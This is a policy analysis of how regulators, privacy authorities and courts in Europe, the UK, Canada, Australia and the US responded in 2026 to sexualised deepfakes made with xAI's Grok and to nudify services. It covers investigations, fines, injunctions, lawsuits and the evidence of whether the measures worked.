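X had to pay €120 million in the transparency case, the first to end in a fine under the DSA, according to MLex's *As EU DSA enforcement ramps up, 2026 will be a crucial year*. Days before the fine, *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (Jóźwiak, 2025) examined how the Commission enforced the duties on systemic risk, the kind now at issue over Grok. If the Grok case moves at the pace of the transparency case, a decision would come in early 2028.

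Ofcom defends its pace by arguing that a fair process makes its decisions robust and ensures "that they stick". A company that did not get a proper chance to reply has a good ground for appeal, and X does go to court and sometimes wins, as the Australian judgment shows. That case is imperfect evidence for patience, though, because eSafety lost by misreading which law applied, and more months of collecting documents would not have helped.

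The defence explains why a fine takes a long time, but not why the public should learn so little in the meantime or why nothing about Grok itself should change until the end. The Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases where users face serious harm, but is not known to have done so over Grok. Ofcom's emergency option is to ask a court to cut off money or access, which is a crude way to deal with one feature of a whole social network. An order to switch off only that feature during the investigation would suit a case like this better.

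Regulators could also begin with a smaller case. Whether X updated its risk assessment before letting Grok edit strangers' photos is close to a yes-or-no question, because regulators can check whether the document exists. Ofcom began by investigating the whole range of duties and narrowed the scope nine months later. If it had started with only the missing or inadequate assessment and left the harder questions about safeguards for later, it might already have reached a provisional decision. The drawback is that X could pay a modest penalty for bad paperwork and treat the matter as closed.

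A faster fine would not necessarily have changed the product either. Chapman (2026) argues in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* that technology companies have absorbed a decade of fines without changing how they do business, and notes that Google's parent company, Alphabet, takes in $1.3 billion a day. He wants regulators to specify design changes and have independent monitors measure the results. The Commission already accepted a monitoring trustee in 2025 as part of an agreement with the shopping platform AliExpress.

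The July agreement with X may help here indirectly. X had to submit a plan for giving researchers access to its data, and the Commission accepted it on 16 July. X had refused the Delft team this kind of access the previous autumn. If X keeps to the plan, outsiders could measure Grok's public output again without collecting it page by page, and the Commission could check X's claims against their counts.

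There is wider evidence that new duties alone do not guarantee results. At a November hearing recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the committee's chair cited Ofcom's own research, which found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Online Safety Act's child safety duties took effect. Nine months is early, and children's exposure is a different problem from Grok's images, but the research measured outcomes, and the Grok investigations have not yet published any such measurements.

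### Pressure from Washington

Critics of the Commission suspect that US pressure is another reason for the delay. Vergnolle writes that European regulators face intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the DSA. In December 2025, a few weeks before the Grok case opened, the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans over what it called censorship of Americans. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the Act, and Imran Ahmed, the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

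Britain has also faced American pressure. The congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna called for sanctions over a possible ban on X. Simmons & Simmons noted in January that critics accused Ofcom of eroding American free speech rights through its enforcement, and that a challenge in another case was already before a US court. Ofcom says any company serving people in the UK must follow UK law, wherever it is based. Collecting a fine from a company with few assets in Britain may still be difficult, though the X company under investigation is Irish.

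Outsiders cannot tell whether this pressure has slowed the Grok cases, and the evidence from the Commission's record in 2026 is mixed. It continued to pursue American companies, issuing preliminary findings against Meta in July over addictive design and on 3 December over scam advertisements. But two of the year's fines went to the Chinese-owned companies Temu and AliExpress, and AliExpress's €550 million fine was more than four times what X had paid. The American cases may be at an earlier stage. Preliminary findings on Grok would be the clearest sign that the Commission is willing to pursue Musk's companies on this subject as well.

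## Using privacy law: Canada, Ireland and the UK

On 3 February 2026, Ofcom explained why it could not investigate Grok's separate app and website. The same day, another British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened investigations into X and xAI. The ICO enforces data protection law, which applies to almost any organisation that handles information about people, whether or not it runs a platform. Canada and Ireland have also used this kind of law against Grok's image tools. Of the three privacy regulators, only Canada's Privacy Commissioner is known to have reached a finding.

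### Why a fake picture is personal data

Canada's privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, covers "information about an identifiable individual". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart define personal data in much the same way. None of these laws requires the information to be true. A bank that has recorded the wrong date of birth for a customer still holds personal data about her, which is why she can ask the bank to correct it.

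The Privacy Commissioner of Canada similarly found that a Grok picture is a woman's personal information when it appears to show her, even if the body is invented. Brazil's data protection agency had reached the same conclusion in January.

Even if that reasoning is wrong, the photo that the user started from is real. When Grok edits a photo, the companies collect it, use it to generate a new image and disclose the result. PIPEDA regulates each of these steps, so it covers an image that a user makes in the Grok app and never shares. It also protects people who have never had an account with X or xAI.

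PIPEDA applies to a foreign company that has a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, even if it has no office there. X Corp. reported about 8.8 million daily users in Canada in April 2025, and xAI reported about 1.3 million in February 2026.

Privacy law does not help when an image does not show an identifiable person. A sexual image of an invented child is nobody's personal data, so a privacy regulator has to leave it to the police or to an online safety regulator.

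### The duties X and xAI broke

Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was already investigating X when the scandal broke. On 15 January he expanded that investigation and opened one into xAI (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X*, 2026). He published his findings on 11 June, well ahead of Ofcom and the European Commission.

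Dufresne found that both companies had broken their duty to obtain consent. Under his office's guidelines, a company generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive, if people would not expect the company to use it that way, or if the use creates a real risk of significant harm. Sexualised deepfakes met all three conditions. People who post a holiday photo for their friends do not expect a stranger to turn it into a sexual image, and some of the people shown had not posted the photo themselves. The companies acknowledged that they had no process for obtaining consent from the people in the pictures.

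They had also broken the duty to use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Dufresne accepted that offering an image tool is a legitimate business interest, but not if the tool lets users make sexualised images of identifiable people without their consent. He concluded that the companies could have offered a similar tool at a similar cost with strong safeguards built in before launch. He acknowledged that checking everyone's consent might be impractical on X or in a free chatbot. But he held that the companies had created this difficulty by releasing the tool as they did, and that they had to prevent the sexualised images if they could not check consent.

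The companies mainly argued that their users were responsible. They said the user who types the request is the one who collects and discloses the information, for "personal" or "artistic" purposes to which PIPEDA does not apply. Dufresne replied that X Corp. and xAI built the tool, host it, offer it as part of a business, and receive the photos and prompts.

This dispute matters beyond Canada because, if the companies' argument succeeded, privacy law would hold nobody responsible for a picture made in private. The user would be exempt and the developer would count as a bystander. The companies also said that criminal law could deal with users. According to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026), Dufresne answered that relying on criminal law alone would be reactive. The Canadian lawyer Jasmine Samra concludes from the case that AI developers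 may have to answer for harmful misuse they could have foreseen. That is a fair reading, but no court is known to have ruled on the Commissioner's reasoning.

The harshest findings concern the companies' privacy impact assessments, in which a company works out in advance how a product could harm people's privacy. X Corp.'s assessment covered the image model that Grok had used since December 2024. The company added that model's replacement, Grok Imagine, only in March 2026, eight months after launch and two months into the investigation. The updated assessment described the December incident as evidence that the company's response procedure was effective.

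xAI did foresee that someone might use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Its answer, apart from its existing safeguards, was to limit how many requests people could make without logging in. It rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk and did not consider that large numbers of users might make them.

### What the Commissioner tested

The findings do not mention any test of Grok by the Commissioner's staff. Dufresne relied on the companies' written answers and public sources, including counts by AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. He took no position on the number of images, and did not need to, because the companies did not deny that such images existed.

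Public sources were much less useful for judging whether the fixes had worked, so Dufresne expected the companies to prove it, but they gave him little evidence. X Corp. wrote in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. Dufresne objected that the company had not said how many violations there were before the cut. A fall of about half is also a much weaker claim than the worldwide block that X Brasil had described to the Brazilian authorities in January.

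X Corp. also reported that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after complaints from users in Canada. xAI could not give a similar figure for its separate app and website because it had no reliable way to count harmful images there. Privacy law gave the Commissioner authority over images that users never post, but he could not use it to get information that xAI did not have. A test like the one the Brazilian agency ran on free web versions of Grok would have given him some evidence of his own.

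### What the companies accepted and refused

| Recommendation | The companies' answer |
|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until they can show that safeguards prevent sexualised deepfakes | Refused as unwarranted |
| Within six months, adopt a formal process for spotting privacy problems in new products such as image tools | Accepted, though they said they already had such processes and were refining them |
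| Pay for a yearly independent audit of the safeguards on all three routes, with statistics | Accepted |
| Within six months, show that they regularly look for images that get past the safeguards | Accepted |
| Within three months, report progress on clearer warnings to users and better assessments before release | Accepted |

The companies also promised quarterly reports with evidence that their safeguards work. The audits and reports are to continue until the problem is fully resolved, according to *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026).

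Dufresne said the suspension was a way to "press pause" and give the companies a reason to fix the problem quickly. It would have covered the Grok account on X, which the Asian blocks left open, but it would also have stopped every lawful use of the tool. The Commissioner also never defined how good the safeguards had to be. No filter stops everything, so the companies could not know what result would let them switch the tool back on. A narrower request might have been harder to refuse, such as suspending only the editing of photos of real people until an outside tester measured a failure rate below a stated limit.

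Dufresne announced his investigation on 15 January, so it cannot have caused the fixes that the companies date to 8 and 14 January. The companies later told him about other measures, including better detection of requests to remove clothing and of images showing minors. No one outside the companies has linked any of these measures to a change in Grok's output. The independent audit is the concession most clearly due to Canada, because no other authority is known to have obtained one covering all three routes.

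The audit has been promised but not completed, and the six-month deadlines fall in December 2026. The companies will send their reports to the Commissioner, who has not committed to publishing them. Unless the reports show an independently checked improvement, the Canadian finding remains a symbolic response in the sense used here.

### Why the Commissioner could not insist

Under current law, the Commissioner can investigate, publish findings and make recommendations, but he cannot issue orders or impose fines. He told reporters that the companies had refused the suspension and said, "I can't force them to do it". He would have to go to court, which he called "lengthy" and "expensive", according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot*, Dufresne (2026)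 said that his office needs the power to issue orders and impose fines, and that companies should have a legal duty to design privacy into their products.

A spokesperson for Canada's opposition Conservatives argued instead that the government was seeking new powers without using the laws it already had. That criticism is weak when applied to privacy law, because the Commissioner, who is independent of the government, did use the existing law and the companies declined his main request. The strongest support for the criticism is that he has not gone to court.

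The government introduced a new privacy law, Bill C-36, four days after the findings. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the proposed penalties are up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and up to 25 million dollars or 5% for certain offences. Two earlier reform bills, the first in 2020, never became law. By the summer, the new bill had reached second reading in the House of Commons, but the House had not debated it (Parliament of Canada, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, 2026). Rijo reported on 19 September that its fate depended on the autumn session (*Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026).

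The bill would also move enforcement of privacy law against businesses to a new commission that would handle online safety as well, according to the Department of Justice Canada. The commission could then examine Grok under both laws, but it might have to take over monitoring xAI's promises partway through. New penalties would normally apply only to conduct after the law takes effect, so they are unlikely to apply to what happened in January.

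### Ireland's inquiry

Ireland's privacy regulator can fine companies and order them to change how they use data. It also leads on X for the whole EU, because the company that provides X in Europe is Irish. The Data Protection Commission (2026) notified that company of its inquiry on 16 February and announced it the next day. The inquiry concerns four articles of the GDPR:

- **Article 5** sets out general principles. For example, companies must use personal data fairly and keep it accurate.
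- **Article 6** requires a legal basis for using the data, such as the person's consent.
- **Article 25** requires companies to build data protection into the design of a product and its default settings.
- **Article 35** requires a written impact assessment before a company uses data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people.

The maximum fine for breaches of Articles 5 and 6 is 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, and half that for breaches of Articles 25 and 35. The evidence from Canada could matter most under Article 35. If X's Irish company relied on the same assessment as X Corp., it had no assessment of Grok Imagine until months after its launch.

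The Irish inquiry is narrower than the law allows. It names X's Irish company but not xAI, and it covers Grok's features within the X platform. Even a decision against X might therefore not apply to the separate Grok app.

No decision is publicly known. According to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*, the regulator issued 10 final decisions in 2025 and ended the year with 87 statutory inquiries in progress. They included another inquiry into X, over the use of personal data to train AI models. At that rate, the regulator would need more than eight years to finish them all, though it can give urgent cases priority.

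A decision may not settle the matter either. In 2025 the regulator fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to suspend transfers of European users' data to China, according to Irish Legal News' *Data protection complaints surge by 45 per cent*. By June 2026 it was reconsidering the transfer ban after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

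### The ICO's investigations

The British investigations cover X's Irish company and xAI. The ICO urgently asked them for information by 7 January, four weeks before it opened its formal investigations. The ICO (2026) is examining whether they used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built safeguards into Grok's design and release. RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X’s data processing regarding Grok AI* adds that the regulator will look at whether the companies identified and reduced the risks of manipulated images of real people.

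Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* calls the ICO's route "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path" compared with Ofcom's. The law firm is probably right about scope, because the ICO does not have to decide whether a chatbot searches the web or lets users share content. Companies will probably argue again that users are responsible, but that will be harder under the GDPR, whose British version the ICO enforces. The regulation exempts people's purely personal and household activities, but according to its preamble, it still covers companies that provide the means for those activities.

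The ICO can order changes and fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. When it opened the cases, it had not reached a view on whether the companies had broken the law, and it said it would not comment while the cases were running. If it finds enough evidence of a breach, it must consider the companies' response before deciding.

The ICO may find it harder to enforce a decision against xAI than to reach one. xAI is an American company, so if it refused to pay a fine, the ICO might have to collect it in the United States. The ICO's practical leverage is that xAI wants to keep selling subscriptions in Britain.

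### A quicker way to use the same powers

The Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, has got faster results by approaching companies directly. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people gathered by X's AI agent, Grok Bot. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a Politico report. On 4 December the regulator announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several unnamed companies had dropped plans to train AI on private messages after only a few weeks of talks.

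Neither case involved intimate images, and a company can stop using a source of training data far more easily than it can stop an image tool from undressing people. Outsiders also cannot see what data a company trains on, so they have to trust it to keep these commitments. Still, a regulator with the power to fine could have tried a similar request with Grok in January, asking xAI to switch off edits of real people's photos in Europe until it had written the missing assessment. The Irish regulator was in contact with X from the first press reports, but has not said whether it asked for this.

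## Going to court: the Netherlands, France, the US and private lawsuits

The Irish regulator's quick results depended on companies agreeing to its requests, but a judge can order a company to stop without its agreement. Ofcom and the European Commission have to finish an investigation before they can fine X, and Canada's Privacy Commissioner could only recommend that xAI suspend Grok Imagine. In an urgent civil case brought by a charity or a single victim, a court can rule within weeks and make the developer pay for every day it disobeys. The developer can limit this penalty by complying, whereas a fine punishes what it has already done.

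But a court has no inspectors, so the person who sues has to find the evidence and, after winning, check whether the company obeyed. They also have to pay the lawyers.

### The Amsterdam ban

The Dutch foundation Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*. A victim support fund, Fonds Slachtofferhulp, backed the case. Jahangir calls the ruling the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over sexual abuse content.

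The Amsterdam court decided the case quickly (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026). Offlimits wrote to xAI, X Corp. and X's Irish company on 4 February, telling them to stop, and at first got no answer. It asked for a hearing on 19 February, and the judge ruled on 26 March under a Dutch procedure for urgent matters, which allows a provisional decision without a full trial. The order took effect at once, and an appeal would not suspend it.

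The companies' lawyers replied only after Offlimits had served its summons. In early March they wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could still make non-consensual intimate images, and on 9 March they met Offlimits. After the meeting, Offlimits tested Grok again. It used a photo of a real person to generate a video of that person in a sexualised setting, and Grok did not check whether the person had consented.

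The companies answered that Grok inside X had refused the foundation's prompts when they repeated them. The judge was not persuaded. The companies had said that Grok could not make sexual images of children, but also that nobody could guarantee complete compliance. They had not tested prompts that mentioned a child's age, because such tests are illegal. Anyone checking this kind of safeguard has the same problem, but the judge fairly held the lack of testing against the companies because they had claimed certainty.

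While the case was running, the Delft team collected replies from the Grok account, and some of them contained such images. This supports the judge's doubts and means the companies' categorical denial was wrong, at least for the account.

The judge gave each company a different order:

| Company | What the judge prohibited |
|---|---|
| xAI | Making or spreading images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent; making, spreading, offering or possessing sexual images of children in the Netherlands |
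| X Corp. | Offering Grok as part of X while Grok breaks the ban on undressing images |
| X's Irish company | Offering Grok as part of X while Grok breaks either ban |

Each company must also tell Offlimits in writing how it complies. A company that breaches the order owes €100,000 for each day or part of a day, up to €10 million. The judgment sets this cap for each company, so together they could owe up to €30 million, although the summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, mentions a single cap of €10 million. A company that ignored the order would reach its cap after 100 days and then owe nothing more unless a court set a new penalty.

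The judge based the two bans on different laws. The ban on undressing images relies on the GDPR. Privacy law does not cover images of invented children, so the other ban relies on the general duty of care in Dutch civil law. Offlimits could therefore challenge both kinds of image in one case.

The ban covers undressing images of people who live in the Netherlands, wherever the user is. The judge reasoned that the harm occurs in the Netherlands even if X spreads the picture abroad. A geoblock might satisfy the UK Online Safety Act but not this order, because a user in Texas could still make an undressed image of a woman in Utrecht.

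Offlimits (2026) goes further and says the ruling applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where people live. That is a good argument in practice, since a filter cannot tell from a photo whether a woman lives in Utrecht or Antwerp, and the safest way to comply is to block such edits for everyone. But the ruling gives the woman in Antwerp no legal right she can enforce.

On the day of the ruling, xAI's lawyer referred questions to the company, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). There is no public record of an appeal, a penalty payment, the written confirmations that the judge ordered, or any test of compliance. The sexualised images that WIRED found on grok.com in June would count as a breach only if xAI made them after the order and the people shown live in the Netherlands.

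Free users lost access to Grok Imagine around 19 March, a week after the hearing. The case may have contributed to the paywall, since Offlimits had told the companies on 11 March that it could still make illegal images with both free and paid accounts. But the only explanation reported at the time was growth in the number of users.

The Dutch ban has been a symbolic response so far. Offlimits could easily find out more by repeating its March test with a photo of a Dutch resident and claiming the penalty if Grok still complied.

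### The criminal case in Paris

Prosecutors can search a company's offices and pursue its executives personally, which civil claimants can't do. Hendrix and Jahangir report that, after French lawmakers complained, Paris prosecutors confirmed on 2 January that they would investigate sexual deepfakes made by Grok. French ministers reported Grok's output to the prosecutors the same day and called it "manifestly illegal".

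The prosecutors were already investigating X over claims that it had abused its algorithms and extracted data fraudulently. They widened that investigation to cover sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. On 3 February, they searched X's Paris offices with a police cybercrime unit and Europol, the EU's police agency. They summoned Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on 20 April, along with other X staff as witnesses.

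Musk did not appear. The prosecutors' office told the BBC that the presence or absence of the people it had summoned was "not an obstacle to continuing the investigation". Still, his absence shows that a French summons has little immediate effect on someone who stays in the United States.

The search came almost three weeks after X's 14 January announcement, so it cannot have caused the first fixes. It may be most useful as a source of evidence, since records from X's offices could show what executives knew about Grok's image editing and when. But French criminal investigations are confidential, so outsiders may not see any of this evidence until a trial. Even a trial might reveal little about sexual deepfakes, because they are only one of several subjects in the case.

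### What the US states asked for

California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days after announcing an investigation. Such a letter is a warning that the state may sue, but only a judge can order the company to meet its demands.

On 23 January, 35 attorneys general from US states and territories, Republicans as well as Democrats, wrote to xAI together. Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* lists what they wanted xAI to explain:

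- how it would make sure that Grok could no longer produce non-consensual intimate images or sexual images of children
- how it would eliminate the images that Grok had already made
- how it would act against the users who had requested them
- how it would let X users control whether Grok can edit their content

The last demand would be the most useful for judging later whether the letter had any effect, because neither India's notice nor Brazil's recommendation included it. If X added such a setting soon afterwards, that would be strong evidence that the attorneys general had prompted it.

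They may also have had some influence before they sent the letter. Dave Sunday, Pennsylvania's attorney general, was encouraged that xAI had been willing to meet "in recent days", according to his office. The companies date their worldwide limits on images of real people to 20 January, three days before the letter. These talks could have contributed to the limits, but so could pressure from half a dozen other governments.

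Lawsuits followed the letters. The City of Baltimore (2026) sued SpaceX, xAI and X Corp. on 24 March, accusing them of breaking consumer protection law. Virginia and Oregon brought similar cases on 23 November. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that Virginia is asking a judge to stop further violations, make the companies give up their gains, and award $2,500 for each wilful violation.

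The total would depend mostly on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts each misleading public statement, 100 statements would cost $250,000. If it counts each image, 100,000 images would cost $250 million.

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that xAI removed industry-standard safeguards to win users, and calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". According to the complaint, Grok's published instructions told it to assume users meant well and put few limits on sexual content. The state also accuses X of misleading the public when it announced its fixes in January, because Grok's standalone app and website could still make sexual deepfakes. It says the paywall of 9 January merely made the abuse profitable.

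xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that such images have no place on X or in Grok. It said that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that the people who try to make the images should face prosecution.

Both states rely heavily on investigative reporting. A reporter who retests Grok the day after an announcement and gets a forbidden image has also produced evidence that the announcement was misleading. But consumer protection law suits some victims better than others, because it protects X's users from false promises, and many of the women in the pictures were not relying on anything xAI had said.

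### Who made the image?

Courts in most of the American cases will have to consider whether xAI is legally responsible for a picture that a user asked Grok to make. Platforms' legal immunity comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which an online service does not count as the publisher of information that someone else provides.

xAI argues that the user is the author and Grok the instrument, as it did before the Canadian Commissioner and the Amsterdam judge. It has also acted on that view. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes how xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to generate sexual images of children, while victims were suing xAI on the opposite theory.

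The claimants have the better argument. Section 230 protects a service only for content from another provider, and it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content as a provider. A user and xAI can therefore both be responsible for the same image. Although the user chose the victim, xAI chose the training data and the filters, and offered a "spicy mode". When the image appeared on the Grok account, xAI's system also published it.

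The immunity could still protect the companies against part of a claim. Suppose a user asks the Grok account to undress a woman, downloads the picture, and posts it again from his own account a week later. If she sues over both posts, xAI has a weak defence for the first, but X can defend the second as any platform would defend a user's post, subject to its removal duties under laws such as the Take It Down Act.

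Claimants can also avoid the question of who published the image by arguing that Grok was an unsafe product whose design made the harm likely or, as Virginia and Oregon do, that the companies made false statements. The immunity covers what other people say, so it gives X little protection for its own announcements.

xAI has another possible defence in the constitutional right to free speech. It relies on that right in a case against Minnesota's law on nudify tools, as Stan (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban*, reports. In early September a federal district judge, Donovan Frank, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, quotes his observation that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. The order concerned a state's power to regulate image tools in future, though,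 and did not settle who must pay for the images that Grok has already made.

No American court is publicly known to have ruled on the immunity in a victim's case over Grok. The Amsterdam judge avoided the equivalent question by describing xAI as an internet intermediary that controls what Grok can do, which makes it the right party to prevent unlawful images whether or not it is liable for them alongside the users. The judge found it plausible that the companies were contributing unlawfully to a climate of online abuse, but left open whether they were liable for particular images.

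This makes a court order to stop the images easier to win than compensation. A claimant seeking an order only has to show that xAI controls the tool and that the tool still makes the images, while a claimant seeking compensation has to show that xAI is legally responsible for what happened to her.

### The people who sued

| Claimant | Filed in 2026 | Court | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair, mother of one of Musk's children | 15 January | New York state court | Users made sexualised images from her photos, including one of her as a child |
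| Three teenagers from Tennessee | 16 March | California | A Grok user turned pictures of them into sexual abuse images without their knowledge |
| Jess Asato, a British Labour MP | 3 June | High Court, England | Grok made fake sexualised images of her |
| Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of the website MuslimGirl | 18 November | Federal court, California | Grok posted sexualised images of her, some with her hijab removed |

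St. Clair sued the day after X announced its changes, so her case cannot have caused them. The other cases came even later. None has had a documented effect on Grok, and no final judgment in any of them is publicly known.

The Tennessee teenagers want damages and an immediate order to stop Grok from producing such images. They may have a better chance of getting the order, for the reason the Dutch case illustrates.

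Asato is suing xAI for misuse of private information. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she wants the court to make the company build permanent safeguards into Grok. Because her claim is against the developer, it could in principle cover the standalone Grok app, which Ofcom could not investigate over illegal images.

It also differs from the Dutch order, which prohibits a result and lets xAI decide how to prevent it. Anyone can check compliance with the Dutch order by trying to generate a forbidden image, but xAI will say that no filter can guarantee blocking them all. The company can definitely comply with an order for specific safeguards, but those safeguards may become outdated or turn out not to work. An English judge could combine the two approaches by ordering specific safeguards and setting a maximum failure rate for an independent tester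 to check.

Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint, which remains unproven, also concerns how X handled her reports. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she says she reported the pictures around 2 January and X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. About ten days later, police advised her to make her account private. If what she says is right, a victim cannot tell from her own screen whether X has removed an image and would have to ask someone else to check.

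Anonymous women are bringing a proposed class action in a California federal court, in which a few claimants sue on behalf of a larger group. Another came in August. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports the claim that xAI reuses Grok's abusive output as training data. If that is true, deleting the images would not be enough, because the model would have learned from them. xAI holds the evidence, and claimants usually get access to such records only if their case survives the company's first attempts to have it dismissed.

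### What it costs a victim to sue

The Amsterdam judge ordered the companies to pay Offlimits €2,226.57 in costs, including €735 for the court fee and €1,177 for its lawyers. Dutch courts usually award lawyers' fees on a fixed scale, so Offlimits's actual legal bill was probably much higher. No victim had to pay it or appear in court, because Dutch law lets a foundation sue to protect a group's interests. The judge did not require Offlimits to name the people it represented.

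In the California class action, xAI wanted the women suing it to reveal their names. In late July a judge refused, finding their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The company then tried to have the case paused or moved to Texas. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge rejected that request in late September. Neither ruling decided whether xAI was responsible for the pictures.

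In the US, claimants normally pay their own lawyers even if they win, though in injury and class cases lawyers often work for a share of any award. In England the loser usually pays much of the winner's costs, so Asato could have to pay part of xAI's legal bill if she loses.

A suit like the one Offlimits brought is therefore the cheapest option for someone who mainly wants the images to stop, if her country allows such suits and an organisation is willing to bring one. Offlimits did not ask for damages, so a woman whose photo Grok altered would still need her own case to seek compensation.

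## Acting against nudify services and the companies they depend on

The people behind nudify services mostly hide their identities, whereas a woman who sues xAI knows whom to sue, and the company sends lawyers to court. When San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 nudify websites in August 2024, his office had not yet identified all of them. Victims are in a worse position, because a nudified picture rarely shows which service made it. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that this was a reason for a public authority to act.

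An authority can try to shut down a nudify service without the dispute over safeguards that arose with Grok. It can act against the operator or put pressure on the companies the operator depends on.

### How the services find customers and make money

Customers usually pay for the pictures with credits. In *It Takes a Forum* (2026), Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues found links to 54 commercial services in six Reddit forums for AI pornography between June and November 2025. Some posts carried referral links, and services offered existing customers credits as an incentive to recruit new ones.

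Another method exploits searches for people's names. What *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) calls "gateway" sites show a politician's biography or official portrait beside a link to a nudify tool. Someone who searches for her name can land on one of these pages, one click from the tool.

Some of the operators are registered or based in Europe. Two of the companies San Francisco sued have OÜ in their names, which marks an Estonian company, and eSafety and Ofcom have each acted against a company registered or based in the UK.

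Estimates of the size of the trade are rough. The sites in the San Francisco case received hundreds of millions of visits in a year, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), but the press release does not explain how the office counted them. Visits also don't measure how many images were made, since one visitor may leave at once and another may make dozens.

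The figures for income are weaker. In September 2025 eSafety cited unnamed experts who thought that nudify services worldwide were making "tens of millions of dollars", but it gave no method or time period. Shultz and colleagues also give no method for their figure of millions of euros a year. These estimates are good enough to show that the trade is a real business, but not whether any official action has made it smaller.

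Counts of victims vary even more. Medeiros and colleagues cite at least 600 identified victims at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, based on cases that reached the press or the police. Mantzarlis cites an estimate of 1.2 million children targeted by deepfake nudes, based on what children told interviewers in a survey for UNICEF in 11 countries.

### Australia: warnings, withdrawals and a return

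eSafety's first target was a UK-based company behind some of the most visited nudify websites in the world. It sent the company a formal warning on 2 September 2025, according to its public register, eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes*. The legal basis was an industry standard that requires websites and apps to disrupt and deter sexual images of children. eSafety had received reports that Australian pupils were using the sites on their classmates. It found that the company advertised undressing "any girl" and offered a "schoolgirl" option. If the company did not comply, eSafety could ask a court for a penalty of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

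By 27 November the company had blocked Australians from three services, according to Cyber Daily's *UK-based ‘nudify’ app maker blocks Australian access* (2025). eSafety put their Australian traffic before the block at about 100,000 visits a month. In September it had given the same number as the count of visitors to two services, so the figure is only a rough guide.

This is a measured change in availability, and its cause is much clearer than that of any of Grok's fixes. An Australian regulator sent the company a warning, and the company then withdrew from Australia. A geoblock also suits this problem better than it suited Grok, because a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate is usually in the same country as the victim. Blocking local users therefore blocks the likely abuser, unless he hides his location with a VPN.

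Some customers probably went elsewhere. eSafety (2026) reported in May that Australian traffic to another service, run from Argentina, had risen sharply over six months and reached nearly 40,000 visits a month in March. The UK company left the market during roughly the same period. Even if displaced customers made all of those visits, they would replace only two fifths of the traffic the UK company lost. But smaller services may have gained some of the rest, and eSafety did not publish the Argentine service's earlier traffic.

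The UK company's three services also came back. By May they had a new owner and were checking users' ages. eSafety does not publicly name nudify services, to avoid advertising them, so outsiders cannot tell whether these returned under their old names or whether the new owner is connected to the previous one.

A second set of rules, codes that took effect in March 2026, requires AI services that can produce sexually explicit material to keep out people under 18. eSafety contacted the Argentine provider soon afterwards and got no reply. On 19 May it issued a formal direction with a 14-day deadline, which it could follow with a penalty or an order for search engines to delist the site. The provider then blocked Australians from that service and two associated ones. According to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*, the landing pages stayed up, but with blurred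 content and no way to log in.

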